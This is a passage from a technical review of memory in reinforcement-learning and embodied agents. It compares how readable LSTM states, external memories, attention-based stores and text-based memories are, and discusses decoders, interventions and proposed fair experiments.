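Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) show the same effect more clearly in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained an agent without a camera in a single house, using coordinates that stayed the same in every episode. The agent learned almost perfect shortest paths in that house, but never reached the goal in a new one. To find out whether an LSTM state can hold a map, they had to train agents in many houses and test them in unfamiliar ones.

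### Maps in the LSTM state of a blind agent

For this main experiment, Wijmans and colleagues used nearly 500 three-dimensional replicas of real buildings for training and 18 others for testing. The agent has to reach a point given by its coordinates. It has no camera or collision sensor, and at each step it senses only its position and heading relative to the start. Its LSTM has three layers of 512 units, and each unit stores a hidden value and a cell value, so the full state contains 3,072 numbers.

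The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of 1,008 test episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, or zero for a failed episode. A hand-written method that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it meets had an efficiency of 46%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

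#### Collisions and long-term memory

A linear decoder predicted from the LSTM state whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on held-out data. The agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward but its position hardly changes. When Wijmans and colleagues retrained the decoder with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, it reached 96% accuracy using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers.

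An LSTM has no addresses, but this kind of search can find where the network stores a particular fact. However, the observer has to know which fact to look for and repeat the search for every new fact and every newly trained agent.

Wijmans and colleagues also tested how far back the trained agent's memory reaches. At each step, they rebuilt the LSTM state from zero using only the last k observations. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This is an intervention on the agent's memory, but the agent was not trained on such shortened histories, so some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar states. New agents trained with a fixed limit did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even those with a 256-step limit, the longest that was feasible to train, did not match the agent with unlimited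 memory.

#### Floor plans and forgotten detours

The next decoder predicted a floor plan from the agent's final LSTM state, marking each spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path as open floor or not. In new buildings, the predicted and true open floor overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained LSTM that received the same observations. Overlap is the area that both plans mark as open divided by the area that at least one of them marks as open. If both plans mark the same amount of open floor, 32.5% means that about half of the predicted floor is in the right place, and 12.5% means about a fifth.

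Training clearly improved the map. But the decoder was a deep convolutional network that could learn what buildings usually look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. A good additional baseline would give the decoder the agent's exact path and no LSTM state. If this produced an equally good floor plan, the state might hold only a record of the route.

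The LSTM state holds part of the route. A decoder could use it to estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, with an average error of 1.0 metre. The error was 3.2 metres when the decoder was given a state from a different episode. The decoder did worse on detours, in which the agent wanders off and comes back in a rough loop. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours because they don't help it reach the goal.

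Detours were common, with at least one in 62% of the hand-labelled episodes, and lasted 101 steps on average. Unlike the LSTM agent, MERLIN would store a row for each of those 101 steps. An observer could use the log to find the rows long afterwards, whether or not the agent ever read them. The external memory is therefore the better record of particular past moments, but the LSTM state may be easier to work with as a compact summary of the useful part of the route, because the agent has already discarded much of the rest.

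#### A second agent inherits the state

Wijmans and colleagues then tested whether another agent could use the LSTM state. After the first agent reached its goal, a second agent of the same design, trained on tasks of this kind, started where the first had started, with the first agent's final state. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, and it followed walls much less.

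The inherited state accounts for about 13 of the 22 points of improvement. Second agents that started with an empty state, or with one from an untrained LSTM, also beat the first agent, by about nine points. Roughly three of those nine points arise because the second agent skipped the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Without those failures, the first agent's efficiency would have been about 66%.

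A gain of 13 points is still substantial. The state was just as useful for travelling from the goal back to the start, so it is more than a list of actions to repeat. Second agents with the inherited state also cut out far more of the first agent's detours than the controls did.

The evidence for shortcuts across unvisited floor is weaker. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. A forward step is 0.25 metres, so walking along the other side of a corridor would produce a similar distance.

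The second agent in effect decodes the first agent's state by navigating with it. Its training taught it to extract whatever was useful from that state, so its success shows that the state contains usable information about the building. It doesn't show that the first agent used that information in the same way. To show that, an observer would have to edit the first agent's state partway through an episode.

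#### Agents that can see

The maps did not clearly show up in agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of floor-plan decoder on a sighted LSTM agent, and the decoded plans overlapped less with the real ones for the trained agent (40.1%) than for an untrained one (42.9%). On a measure that weights open and blocked areas equally, the trained agent scored higher (61.8% versus 53.1%). They consider the evidence inconclusive and suspect that maps develop only when the agent has no easier way to solve the task.

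*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) similarly reports that an LSTM agent with rich visual input took paths that looked more like visual search, probably because it could get the goal information from its view. The blind agents are therefore limited evidence about MERLIN and RL-LSTM, which both have cameras. An LSTM can build a rough map when the task requires one, but many sighted navigation agents may not need one.

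### Other recurrent navigators from 2025 and 2026

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an agent that steers a simulated drone past other aircraft. Linear decoders applied to the agent's LSTM state scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's own position, 0.72 for the distance to the nearest other aircraft, and 0.91 for the agent's next action. The action score is the least surprising, because the policy chooses the action from that same state. The more useful finding is that the state also held information no longer in the current observation.

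*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) adds an intervention. A recurrent agent learned from sparse rewards to take nearly optimal paths through unseen mazes, and disturbing the most informative dimensions of its state made it navigate much worse. This is better evidence than decoding alone that the agent uses the information in its state, but almost any large disturbance could make an agent get lost. It would be more convincing if changing the remembered position of a goal made the agent walk to the new place.

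An LSTM can also learn a spatial code more directly, through training on path integration, which means tracking position by adding up movements. The LSTM in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* learned one this way. Such results show what an LSTM can represent, but they are weaker evidence about what it learns when trained only to reach a goal.

### Viewing recurrent units with DRLViz

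An observer can also look at a recurrent state without training a decoder. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) present an interactive tool for this in *DRLViz*. Their main example is an agent in the video game Doom that has to collect health packs and avoid poison. Its memory is a GRU with 512 units, but the tool would work the same way for an LSTM.

The main display is a grid with one row for each unit and one column for each time step. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. The observer can sort the units by how active they are, how much they change, or how differently they behave during a selected part of the episode. Other panels show the agent's view, its path, its action probabilities, and events such as a health pack coming into view. Selecting part of the path highlights the matching columns in the grid.

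In one episode, fewer than 50 of the 512 units were highly active throughout. Jaunet and colleagues found one unit that changed sharply when the agent picked up poison and then gradually returned to its earlier value. They interpret it as a record of the agent's health, which the agent cannot observe directly. Another time, the unit did not change when the agent touched poison that had just left its view. The agent may not have registered the damage, although a single episode is weak evidence.

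Three experts also used the tool on a different agent, which had 128 units and had to collect four objects in a fixed order. One expert found a unit that seemed to record whether the agent had seen the green armour. After looking at more episodes, the expert changed this to any armour, red or green. Labels for single units can easily be wrong in this way, so an observer should test each label on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

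Finally, Jaunet and colleagues tested how many units the first agent needed by setting the others to zero before each decision. Averaged over 100 episodes per setting, the agent survived 504 steps with all its units, 494 with the 256 most active, and 462 with only 12 chosen using the tool. That is a good result for 12 units, but they report no test with 12 units chosen at random, and steering towards a health pack in plain view may not take much memory.

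DRLViz shows when a unit in an LSTM or GRU changed and where the agent was at the time, which is some of the information a log provides about an external memory. But a unit has no single time of writing, because its value at step 400, for example, may depend on hundreds of earlier updates.

### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares how readable the two kinds of memory are when the agents are equally good and have had the same training. A fair experiment could go like this:

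1. Train all four agents in the two-by-two design above, several times each, with the same inputs. If one agent receives its coordinates, they all should.
2. Choose agents with similar success. In the coloured-sign maze, for example, Parisotto and Salakhutdinov had an LSTM that scored only five points below the gated Neural Map.
3. Feed the same recorded episodes to every agent's network, so that each has seen the goal equally often. Wijmans and colleagues did this with their untrained LSTM. Half of the recordings should come from each agent, because following another agent's path may produce unfamiliar states.
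4. Decode the same facts at the same steps. For the LSTM, use both the hidden and the cell vectors. For the external memory, decode the reads, the rows and the controller's own state separately.

Accuracy alone would be a poor way to report the results, because a large enough decoder with enough data might reach 95% on both memories. Four other measures would show how much work it takes to read each one:

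| Measure | How to get it | Result that would favour the external memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder size | Start with a linear decoder, then add hidden units | A linear decoder is enough for a row but not for the LSTM state |
| Examples needed | Train on 50, 100, 200 mazes and so on | The row's decoder reaches the same accuracy with fewer mazes |
| Units or rows involved | Remove inputs until accuracy falls | One or two rows hold the fact, while the LSTM spreads it over many units |
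| Success of targeted edits | Reverse the decoded fact and count changed choices | Edits to rows change the choice more often and cause fewer other errors |

Comparisons need to account for decoder size. In the goal-decoding test, each decoder had 256 hidden units, but MERLIN's longer input gave its decoder about 490,000 weights in the first layer, compared with about 131,000 for RL-LSTM. Reducing every input to the same length first, for example with principal component analysis, would remove this difference but could also discard the information being tested for.

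A row is also larger than a unit. A MERLIN row has 400 numbers, so a fact stored in one row could involve more numbers than a fact spread over 100 LSTM units. It therefore makes sense to report both the number of rows or units and the total count of numbers they contain. The external memory still has the advantage of a log of reads and writes, which can spare the observer a search.

An observer can reverse the decoded colour in an LSTM state in the same way as in a row of the external memory, with random edits as a control in both cases. An edit to a row may have no effect because other rows also hold the colour, while an edit to an LSTM state may change other facts stored in the same units.

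A simpler option is to compare the external memory and the LSTM state within one agent, which matches their inputs, training and success. In the corridor agent built by Shchendrigin and colleagues, the original cue was easier to decode from the LSTM than from the external memory. But an LSTM may learn to store different information when it works alongside an external memory than when it works alone, so this comparison can't replace the one between separate agents.

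Wijmans and colleagues proposed repeating their experiments on an agent that learns to read and write a map without direct training in mapping. Several existing systems come close to this. The memory in *Multigrid Neural Memory* (2019) came to closely resemble the true map, even though the system saw only 3 by 3 patches at a time. However, the system was trained to find given views within the map. Magnus and colleagues trained their robot's map to predict walls. Zhang and colleagues used no such training, but they decided in advance how to turn the stored numbers into obstacles.

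The forgotten detours would be a good first comparison. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the blind agent has to choose what to keep because its memory is limited. A map with a cell for every place also has room for the detours. If a decoder could recover them from the map but not from an LSTM that navigates equally well, limited memory would be a likely reason the LSTM forgets them. If they were missing from the map too, the agent probably never stores what it doesn't need, and a larger memory would not give an observer a fuller record.

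## Memories that keep past observations or text

Many later agents store every observation, or a description of it, and learn only what to retrieve. This makes writes easy to log, because each entry comes with a known step and often a known position. But an entry may no longer describe a single moment by the time the agent reads it. A text entry can also be false or have no effect on what the agent does.

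### Scene Memory Transformer: rows that mix before the read

Fang, Toshev and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Memory Transformer for Embodied Agents in Long-Horizon Tasks*, built an agent that explores simulated houses. At each step, it combines its camera images, its last action, and its position and heading relative to the start into one vector, which it adds to the memory. It then reads in two stages:

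C = AttBlock(M, M)

output = AttBlock(ψ(o), C)

M is the set of stored rows, and ψ(o) is the vector for the current observation. For each vector in X, AttBlock(X, Y) reads from all the vectors in Y by query and softmax, adds the result to that vector, and passes the sum through a small network. The first stage uses M as both X and Y to produce the encoded rows C. The second stage uses ψ(o) as X and C as Y.

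Suppose the agent sees a sign at step 3 and is in a distant corridor at step 40. In the first stage, row 40 puts a weight of 0.6 on row 3. In the second, the current view puts a weight of 0.9 on encoded row 40. Someone who logged only the second stage would trace the read to the corridor, although the useful information may have come from the sign.

Multiplying the two weights gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for this route from row 3, but that is only a rough guide because each block has eight heads, adds the row's own vector, and transforms the sum. The current observation enters the memory before the first stage, so every encoded row can contain information about the present. Even if a decoder finds a fact in encoded row 3, the agent may not have known it at step 3.

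An observer can avoid some of these problems by working with the rows before they mix. These rows still change at each step, because the agent converts every stored position into its current coordinates. The most direct test is to delete one observation from M and run both stages again. The memory is a set that starts empty and grows, so a set with one row missing should be fairly similar to those the agent normally processes.

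Mixing the rows helps the agent. In a search for six kinds of object, adding the first stage raised the reward by 23.7 points, and the full agent scored 428 in the main test. In a task where the agent had to visit as much of a house as possible, it covered 102.5 half-metre squares in 500 steps. An LSTM agent covered 87.8, barely more than the 86.9 of an agent with no memory. Fang and colleagues show the agent's routes but not its read weights.

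### HCAM: from a chunk to a step

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, introduced the Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory, or HCAM, which divides the past into chunks of consecutive steps. The average of the vectors in a chunk serves as its summary. The agent compares a query with all the summaries, picks the k best chunks, and then reads individual steps within them:

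Rᵢ = softmax over chunks (query · summaryᵢ)

result = Σ Rᵢ × (read within chunk i), summed over the k best chunks

An observer can trace such a read by multiplying each selected chunk's weight by the weights of the steps within it. If a chunk gets a weight of 0.5 and a step within it gets 0.4, that step contributes with a weight of 0.2. The weights of the selected chunks can add up to less than one, because the softmax covers all the chunks and the agent then drops the ones it didn't select.

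The summary can hide a brief event. If a sign is in view for only one step of a 16-step chunk, it makes up a sixteenth of the summary. The agent may then never open that chunk, so the sign's step gets a weight of exactly zero even though its vector would have matched the query well.

Some events are easier to identify from a whole chunk than from a single step. In one task, the agent watches up to eight dancers each perform a 16-step dance, then must go to the one who did a particular dance. No single step identifies a dance, so tracing a read to its strongest step would miss what the agent needs to recall. With one training run per setting, the agent learned this task fairly well even when each layer could open only one chunk, so a log of the opened chunks would be very short.

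HCAM also combines information from different moments, but it does so before storing it. The agent has four layers, each with its own memory of its inputs. The first layer stores something close to the observation. The second stores the output of the first, which already includes whatever the first layer had just read from its memory. A vector stored in the third layer at step 200 may therefore contain information from step 10. To trace everything in that vector, an observer has to look up what the lower layers were reading when the agent stored it.

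#### What the agent reads when it needs an old word

Lampinen and colleagues analysed HCAM's reads in a word-learning task. The agent learned the names of three objects, did an unrelated task, and was then tested on one of the names. It did this four times, with new words each time. The first three tests each covered the latest words, but the fourth unexpectedly went back to a word from the first round. During training, the agent had never had to remember words for that long.

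The agent answered the fourth test correctly in 93 of 100 runs. In those runs, all four layers gave more weight to the first chunk from the original learning phase than they had in the third test, when the agent didn't need that chunk. This is good evidence that the reads depend on the question. But the fourth test also came later than the third, so asking about a recent word in the fourth test would be a closer control. The seven failures could show whether the agent didn't read the right chunk or read it and still chose wrongly.

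The analysis shows which chunks the agent read, but not which steps within them. It also used an agent whose separate short-term memory covered a much longer period than intended. With that error fixed, agents scored 82.8% on an easier version of the test that left out the unrelated tasks, compared with 49.3% for agents with a standard transformer memory. In the two runs the paper shows in detail, the weights are from before the agent dropped all but the best 16 chunks, so it never opened some of the chunks with visible weight.

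HCAM agents can also navigate unfamiliar neighbourhoods. In a task built from street photographs, where the agent has to reach as many goals as it can, they scored 26.8. The standard transformer memory scored 19.9, and MERLIN scored about half as much as HCAM. The attention analysis doesn't cover this task. The four-step chunks overlap by one step here, so an observer would have to add up the contributions from both chunks for each shared step.

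### Grouping memories by place

*Spatially-Aware Transformer for Embodied Agents* (Cho, Yoon and Ahn, 2024) groups memories into chunks by place instead of by consecutive steps, which can cover several rooms. Each chunk contains steps from only one room, even if the agent left and came back between them. The environment labels the agent's current room, and each stored vector is the sum of vectors for the observation, the time and the place.

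Inspection is also simpler because every layer reads the same stored vectors, which never mix with one another. A weight on a row therefore refers to one moment in one room in every layer.

Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of eight rooms, each with a dancer. The model gets a picture of one dancer, with no information about location, and has to name the dance performed in the opposite room. In the published example, the third layer attends to the room of the dancer in the picture, and the fourth attends to the room opposite. This looks like a two-step lookup, in which the model first locates the dancer and then reads from the opposite room.

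It is one of the clearest published traces for this kind of memory, although it comes from a prediction task in which the agent wanders at random. An observer could test the explanation by changing the room label on the stored views of that dancer. If the explanation is right, the fourth layer should move to the room opposite the new label.

The designers supplied the spatial part of this record. A version without room labels failed completely on a similar task, and one that received the agent's movements but not the rooms did better, though still poorly. The trace is therefore evidence that the model learned to use a map reference, but not that it inferred where the rooms were.

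When the memory is full, the model chooses one of several named rules for what to discard, such as the oldest entry or the oldest one from the most visited room. This choice is learned, and a person can read it directly. In one test, an agent whose memory held only 40 steps spent four steps in a room with a coloured box and 80 steps in a second room, then had to pick the box of the same colour. It learned to discard entries from the most visited room, which preserved the colour, whereas discarding the oldest entries would have lost it.

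### Memory bits

Agents with memory that a person can read predate all the networks above. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave agents a few bits of memory. An agent could set each bit to 1 or 0, and it saw the bits along with each observation. In the simplest example, a cart travels back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, with one position in between, but can't sense whether it is loaded.

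The cart needs only one bit of memory. It sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and drives towards the loading point while the bit is 1. At the loading point it resets the bit to 0, then drives back while the bit is 0. There are three positions and two values of the bit, so an observer can write out the cart's whole policy as six cases.

Even here, the format doesn't determine what the bit means. A cart that used 0 for the outward trip and 1 for the return would do just as well, so two training runs could settle on opposite codes. The observer has to work out from the six cases that 1 means "go and load". Peshkin and colleagues present this example as a solution to the problem, not as an inspection of a trained cart.

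### Semantic HELM: observations turned into words

Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic HELM*, used words as the contents of a memory. Their agent works as follows:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, compares the current image with a fixed vocabulary and picks the closest word or words.
2. A language model receives these words, along with earlier ones that it still holds, and compresses them into a vector.
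3. The policy receives this vector and the current image, and picks an action.

CLIP and the language model stay frozen, so the agent learns only how to act on the vector. An observer can read exactly what enters the memory, but the output is a vector of numbers, and showing which words it preserves requires a decoder, as with an LSTM.

#### Checking the stored words

Paischer and colleagues checked the words against the images. Some of the mistakes mattered much less than others:

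| Task | In view | Stored word | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an object at the end of a corridor | A ball | "miner" | None visible, because a key gets a different word |
| Match an object at the end of a corridor | A key | "narrow" | None visible, for the same reason |
| Survive in a wild landscape | The feelers of a bee | "sword" | Unknown, because the agent was acting at random |
| Say whether an object has appeared before | Two different objects | "tuber" for both | The words alone cannot distinguish the objects |

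In the corridor task, the agent sees an object in the first room and must choose the same object at the end. The memory describes a ball as "miner", which is inaccurate, but the agent only needs the two objects to have different names. The agent solved the task within two million steps, while an LSTM agent needed about five million. An observer who judged the memory by the accuracy of its words would have wrongly expected the agent to fail.

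However, performance dropped sharply when Paischer and colleagues replaced the matching with an arbitrary mapping from images to words. This is slightly puzzling, since "miner" and "narrow" look arbitrary too. The new mapping may have given the ball and the key the same word, or given each of them several words. Checking the logs of stored words could confirm this.

The "tuber" error shows the value of a readable memory. In that task, the agent sees a stream of objects and often has to remember as many as 50. Anyone reading the log can immediately see that two of them share a name. Paischer and colleagues suspected that the images were too small, and when they gave CLIP larger ones, it assigned the objects different words. Finding the same fault in an LSTM would require a decoder and a guess about which objects to compare. Despite such errors, the agent clearly outperformed all the others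 within ten million steps. Two strong agents with learned memories did no better than one that always gives the same answer.

The survival task shows that an agent may not need a readable memory, since even correct words can add little to the information the policy gets from the current image. Many of the stored words were sensible, and the agent scored 0.155 on a scale where 1 is human performance. An agent without memory scored 0.146, and the difference was not statistically significant. A longer run of the memoryless agent matched other agents that had memories.

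Longer descriptions give more detail but can be wrong in more ways. The captioning model that Paischer and colleagues tried usually named the right objects, colours and shapes but often combined them wrongly. For example, it described a frog beside a rock as being on top of it. Such a caption sounds plausible but would give a navigation agent the wrong location.

### Ella: events with a time and a place

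*Ella* describes agents that live in simulated cities and plan their days with a large language model. Their episodic memory is a list of events, each with a creation time, a last retrieval time, a location, a named place, a text description and an image from the agent's point of view. A second store holds general knowledge about people, objects and buildings. An observer can read almost everything, including many of the queries, such as "Things to consider for my schedule today."

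An observer can also read the closeness, relevance and recency scores that rank these events, but the ranking can be unintuitive. The agent computes closeness as one divided by the distance, then rescales it so that the nearest event gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. For events 1, 10 and 100 metres away, the scores are 1, 0.09 and 0, so the two distant events get almost the same score. Recency is measured from an event's last retrieval, so retrieving an event makes it more likely to be retrieved again soon. The observer should therefore save all three scores at each read.

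A stored event can accurately record a false statement. When a conversation ends, the language model summarises it and stores the summary. If a neighbour gave the wrong time for a party, an accurate summary will contain the wrong time. The observer has to check separately whether the neighbour gave that time and whether it was correct.

The experiments measure task success and don't count how many events were wrong, so they only indirectly indicate how much errors in perception matter. In one test, agents had to persuade others to attend a party, and 53.4% of the community turned up. When the simulator gave the agents perfect outlines of the objects in view, this rose to 57.8%. In a second test, where a leader had to organise a shopping trip, the share of items bought barely changed, from 32.5% to 33.2%, and in one of the three cities it fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

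They also don't show which events the agents used. Ella's agents did better than those of an earlier system, which had a simpler text memory and brought 33.3% of the community to the party. But the earlier system also ran on a weaker language model, so the memory may account for only part of the difference.

### Spatial Memory Agent: scoring memories by their results

*Spatial Memory Agent* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) records how well a system does when it retrieves each memory. The system answers questions about images, such as whether a banana would fit above a microwave, and doesn't navigate. Each memory is a card with an earlier question, a summary of what happened and a general lesson. A frozen vision-language model writes the cards after seeing the correct answers, then uses them to answer new questions.

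Each card has a reliability score:

v = (λv₀ + c) / (λ + n)

Here n is the number of times the system has retrieved the card, c is the total reward from those retrievals, and v₀ is the starting score. A larger λ makes the score move away from v₀ more slowly. For example, with v₀ = 0.5 and λ = 2, a card retrieved for eight questions, all answered correctly, gets a score of (1 + 8)/10 = 0.9.

The score is a track record and doesn't show that the card caused the correct answers. Every card retrieved for a question gets the same credit, so a useless card that always appears with a useful one will have the same score. A card can also score well because its questions are easy. Without any memory, one of the models answered 85.7% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 41.6% on another, so a card that the model ignored would look far more reliable on the first.

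This affects the most striking result, that accuracy was 19.3% for questions whose cards had the lowest average scores and 97.3% for those with the highest. Zhang and colleagues note that the trend may partly reflect benchmark difficulty.

The evidence that the cards as a whole matter is stronger. On a robotics benchmark, the same model scored 54.1% without cards and 68.5% with them. Removing the lessons lowered the score to 65.0%, and removing the summaries lowered it to 65.3%. The model's weights were frozen, so retraining can't explain these differences. To show that a particular card matters, an observer would have to run the model on the same question with and without that card, or replace it with one that gives a different lesson.

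Readable lessons can also lower accuracy. With the smallest model, cards from an earlier method that learned only from rewards reduced average accuracy from 60.6% to 58.7%.

### When designers choose the format

In all these systems, a memory is readable largely because its designers chose what an entry looks like. In the survival task in *Semantic HELM*, for example, the episodes with sensible words came from an agent that acted at random, and its memory was as readable as a trained agent's would have been. Likewise, a list of events with times and locations is an episodic record by design, even if the agent never retrieves anything from it. In MERLIN, by contrast, training led one head to read memories from around the goal, although nobody had specified what the heads should fetch.

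The designers' choice still makes the memory much easier to inspect. In a simulator, a program can compare each description with what was in view and count the errors, with no decoder to train. Interventions on stored text are also easier to interpret than changes to a learned vector. In the corridor task, an observer could change "miner" to "narrow" throughout the stored history and run the language model again. The agent often receives both words, so if it then chose the key instead of the ball, an unfamiliar input would be a less likely explanation.

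For an agent like Ella's, the accuracy of memory and its use should be measured separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's memory correctly records 90% of the events it needs. The agent retrieves half of those when they matter, and 40% of the retrieved ones change what it does. Only 18% of the needed events guide the agent correctly, although someone reading the memory would find 90% of them recorded correctly. To measure both, a test would have to let the agent write its own entries, check them against the simulator, and then swap the entries it retrieves to see whether its actions change.
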